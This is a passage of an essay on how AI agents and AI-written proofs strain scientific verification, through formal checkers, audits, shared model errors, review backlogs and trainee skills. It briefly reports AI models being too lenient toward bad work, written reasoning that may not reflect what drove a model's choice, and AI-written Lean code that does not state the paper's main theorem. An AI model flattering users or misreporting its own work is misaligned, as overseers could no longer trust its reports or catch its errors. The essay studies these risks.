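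People use several proof checkers because any one of them could have a bug, and they hope the others would not share it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Humans still have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examined 290 theorems that came with code and found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A mathematician can notice such a mismatch by reading a short statement,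 without following the proof.

Nobody can build an equivalent checker for measurements, because measurements depend partly on things outside the computer. If ATLAS measured every photon energy 1% too high, a formally verified program would correctly calculate the mass of each photon pair from those energies and get an answer 1% too high. A programmer could add "the energies are correct" as an assumption, and the checker would confirm that the result follows from it. But somebody would still have to test assumptions like this on the detector, which in OPERA's case meant finding a loose connector.

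Testing such assumptions also takes laboratory skill. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* notes that AI models have learned much of what is in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that scientists build up through years of practice and failure. Scientists can now write down some of this craft in text files as instructions for an agent. Such files could cover what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but probably not skills such as judging how much grease to put on a thread.

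### No one able to explain a step

The clearest evidence that AI can leave people with steps they can't explain comes from mathematics. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody can have read all of it before the community certified it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to explanations of its new ideas. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

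When no person understands a result, something is lost even if the result is certain. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them for many other things. Aaronson acknowledges that AI models might use the ideas as well, but then people would be leaving the understanding to the models too.

In experimental physics the evidence is weaker. The agents in the Moreno study left code and notes that a physicist could follow, and even traced the likely cause of their worst error. But *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that agents make thousands of decisions without human involvement, which makes it hard to see what happened, who is responsible and whether the result is reproducible.

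*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that agents may in some ways be easier to audit than people. A laboratory could store an agent's reasoning, intermediate data and code, whereas a physicist who has left the field has probably forgotten why they chose a particular cut. But these records help only if somebody reads them, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its choice. Asking the agent years later may not work either. Resnik and colleagues point out that updates keep changing these systems, so it is unclear when one is still the same system.

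### Reviewers who share one model's errors

Suppose each of five reviewers catches 70% of the faults in an analysis. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all five miss a given fault is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. Now suppose the reviewers all run on one model, as those in the Moreno study did, and that 10% of faults are of a kind the model never recognises. All five then miss at least 10% of the faults, and a hundred more copies would miss them too.

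The 10% is invented, and the real figure for physics analyses is unknown. The nearest evidence concerns a bias that many models might share. The title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) states its main finding, which is based on a large survey. If models are generally reluctant to reject bad work, even reviewers built on different models could be too lenient in the same cases.

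People who check Lean proofs have taken this risk more seriously. Breitner writes that a public collection now holds 36 checkers, partly in response to a spate of bugs found in 2026. A collaboration could measure the risk by planting known errors in old analyses, then comparing the errors that several copies of one model miss with those that a mixed group of models and physicists misses.

### Output faster than review

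There is more evidence that AI produces work faster than people can check it. OpenAI published its hundreds of papers on a single day. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they called normal for research at this level. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, Xena wrote that in many cases people had still not done the necessary tests systematically.

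Scientists in other fields report similar pressure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that AI output needed substantial checking. These are the scientists' own estimates, collected by a company that sells AI.

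Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The follow-up rate is a rough measure of how often they checked the output, because they could have checked it elsewhere and some follow-ups only asked for clarification.

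Researchers still disagree about whether this lets more errors into the literature. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that false positives could increase, and that journals and conferences will have to verify claims much more strictly. The danger is probably greatest where no automatic checker exists. Mathematicians using one could certify 17 million lines in a day, while CMS members spent months reviewing one search.

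### Fewer trained successors

If agents do the routine work, fewer people may learn to judge it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that automation could erode essential skills and weaken the training of future scientists, according to the Hastings Center's summary of their essay, *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach students later. EconoTimes reports that Ai2 concluded from its study that the effect depends on the person. Automating a familiar procedure can save an experienced scientist time, while trainees may learn more by doing it themselves.

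This is a warning and one person's precaution, not a measurement of lost skill. The argument is still strong for large experiments, because they train people through the kind of work that agents do well. For example, newcomers to ATLAS can qualify as authors by writing validation software. If agents took over such jobs, the software might be just as good, but newcomers would spend less time learning from specialists, and supervisors would see less of how carefully the newcomers worked. A collaboration could keep some tasks for people even when agents would be faster.

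Any harm would take years to appear. A student who skips this work in 2026 may not have to judge someone else's calibration until the late 2030s, when many of the specialists who could have taught them will have retired.
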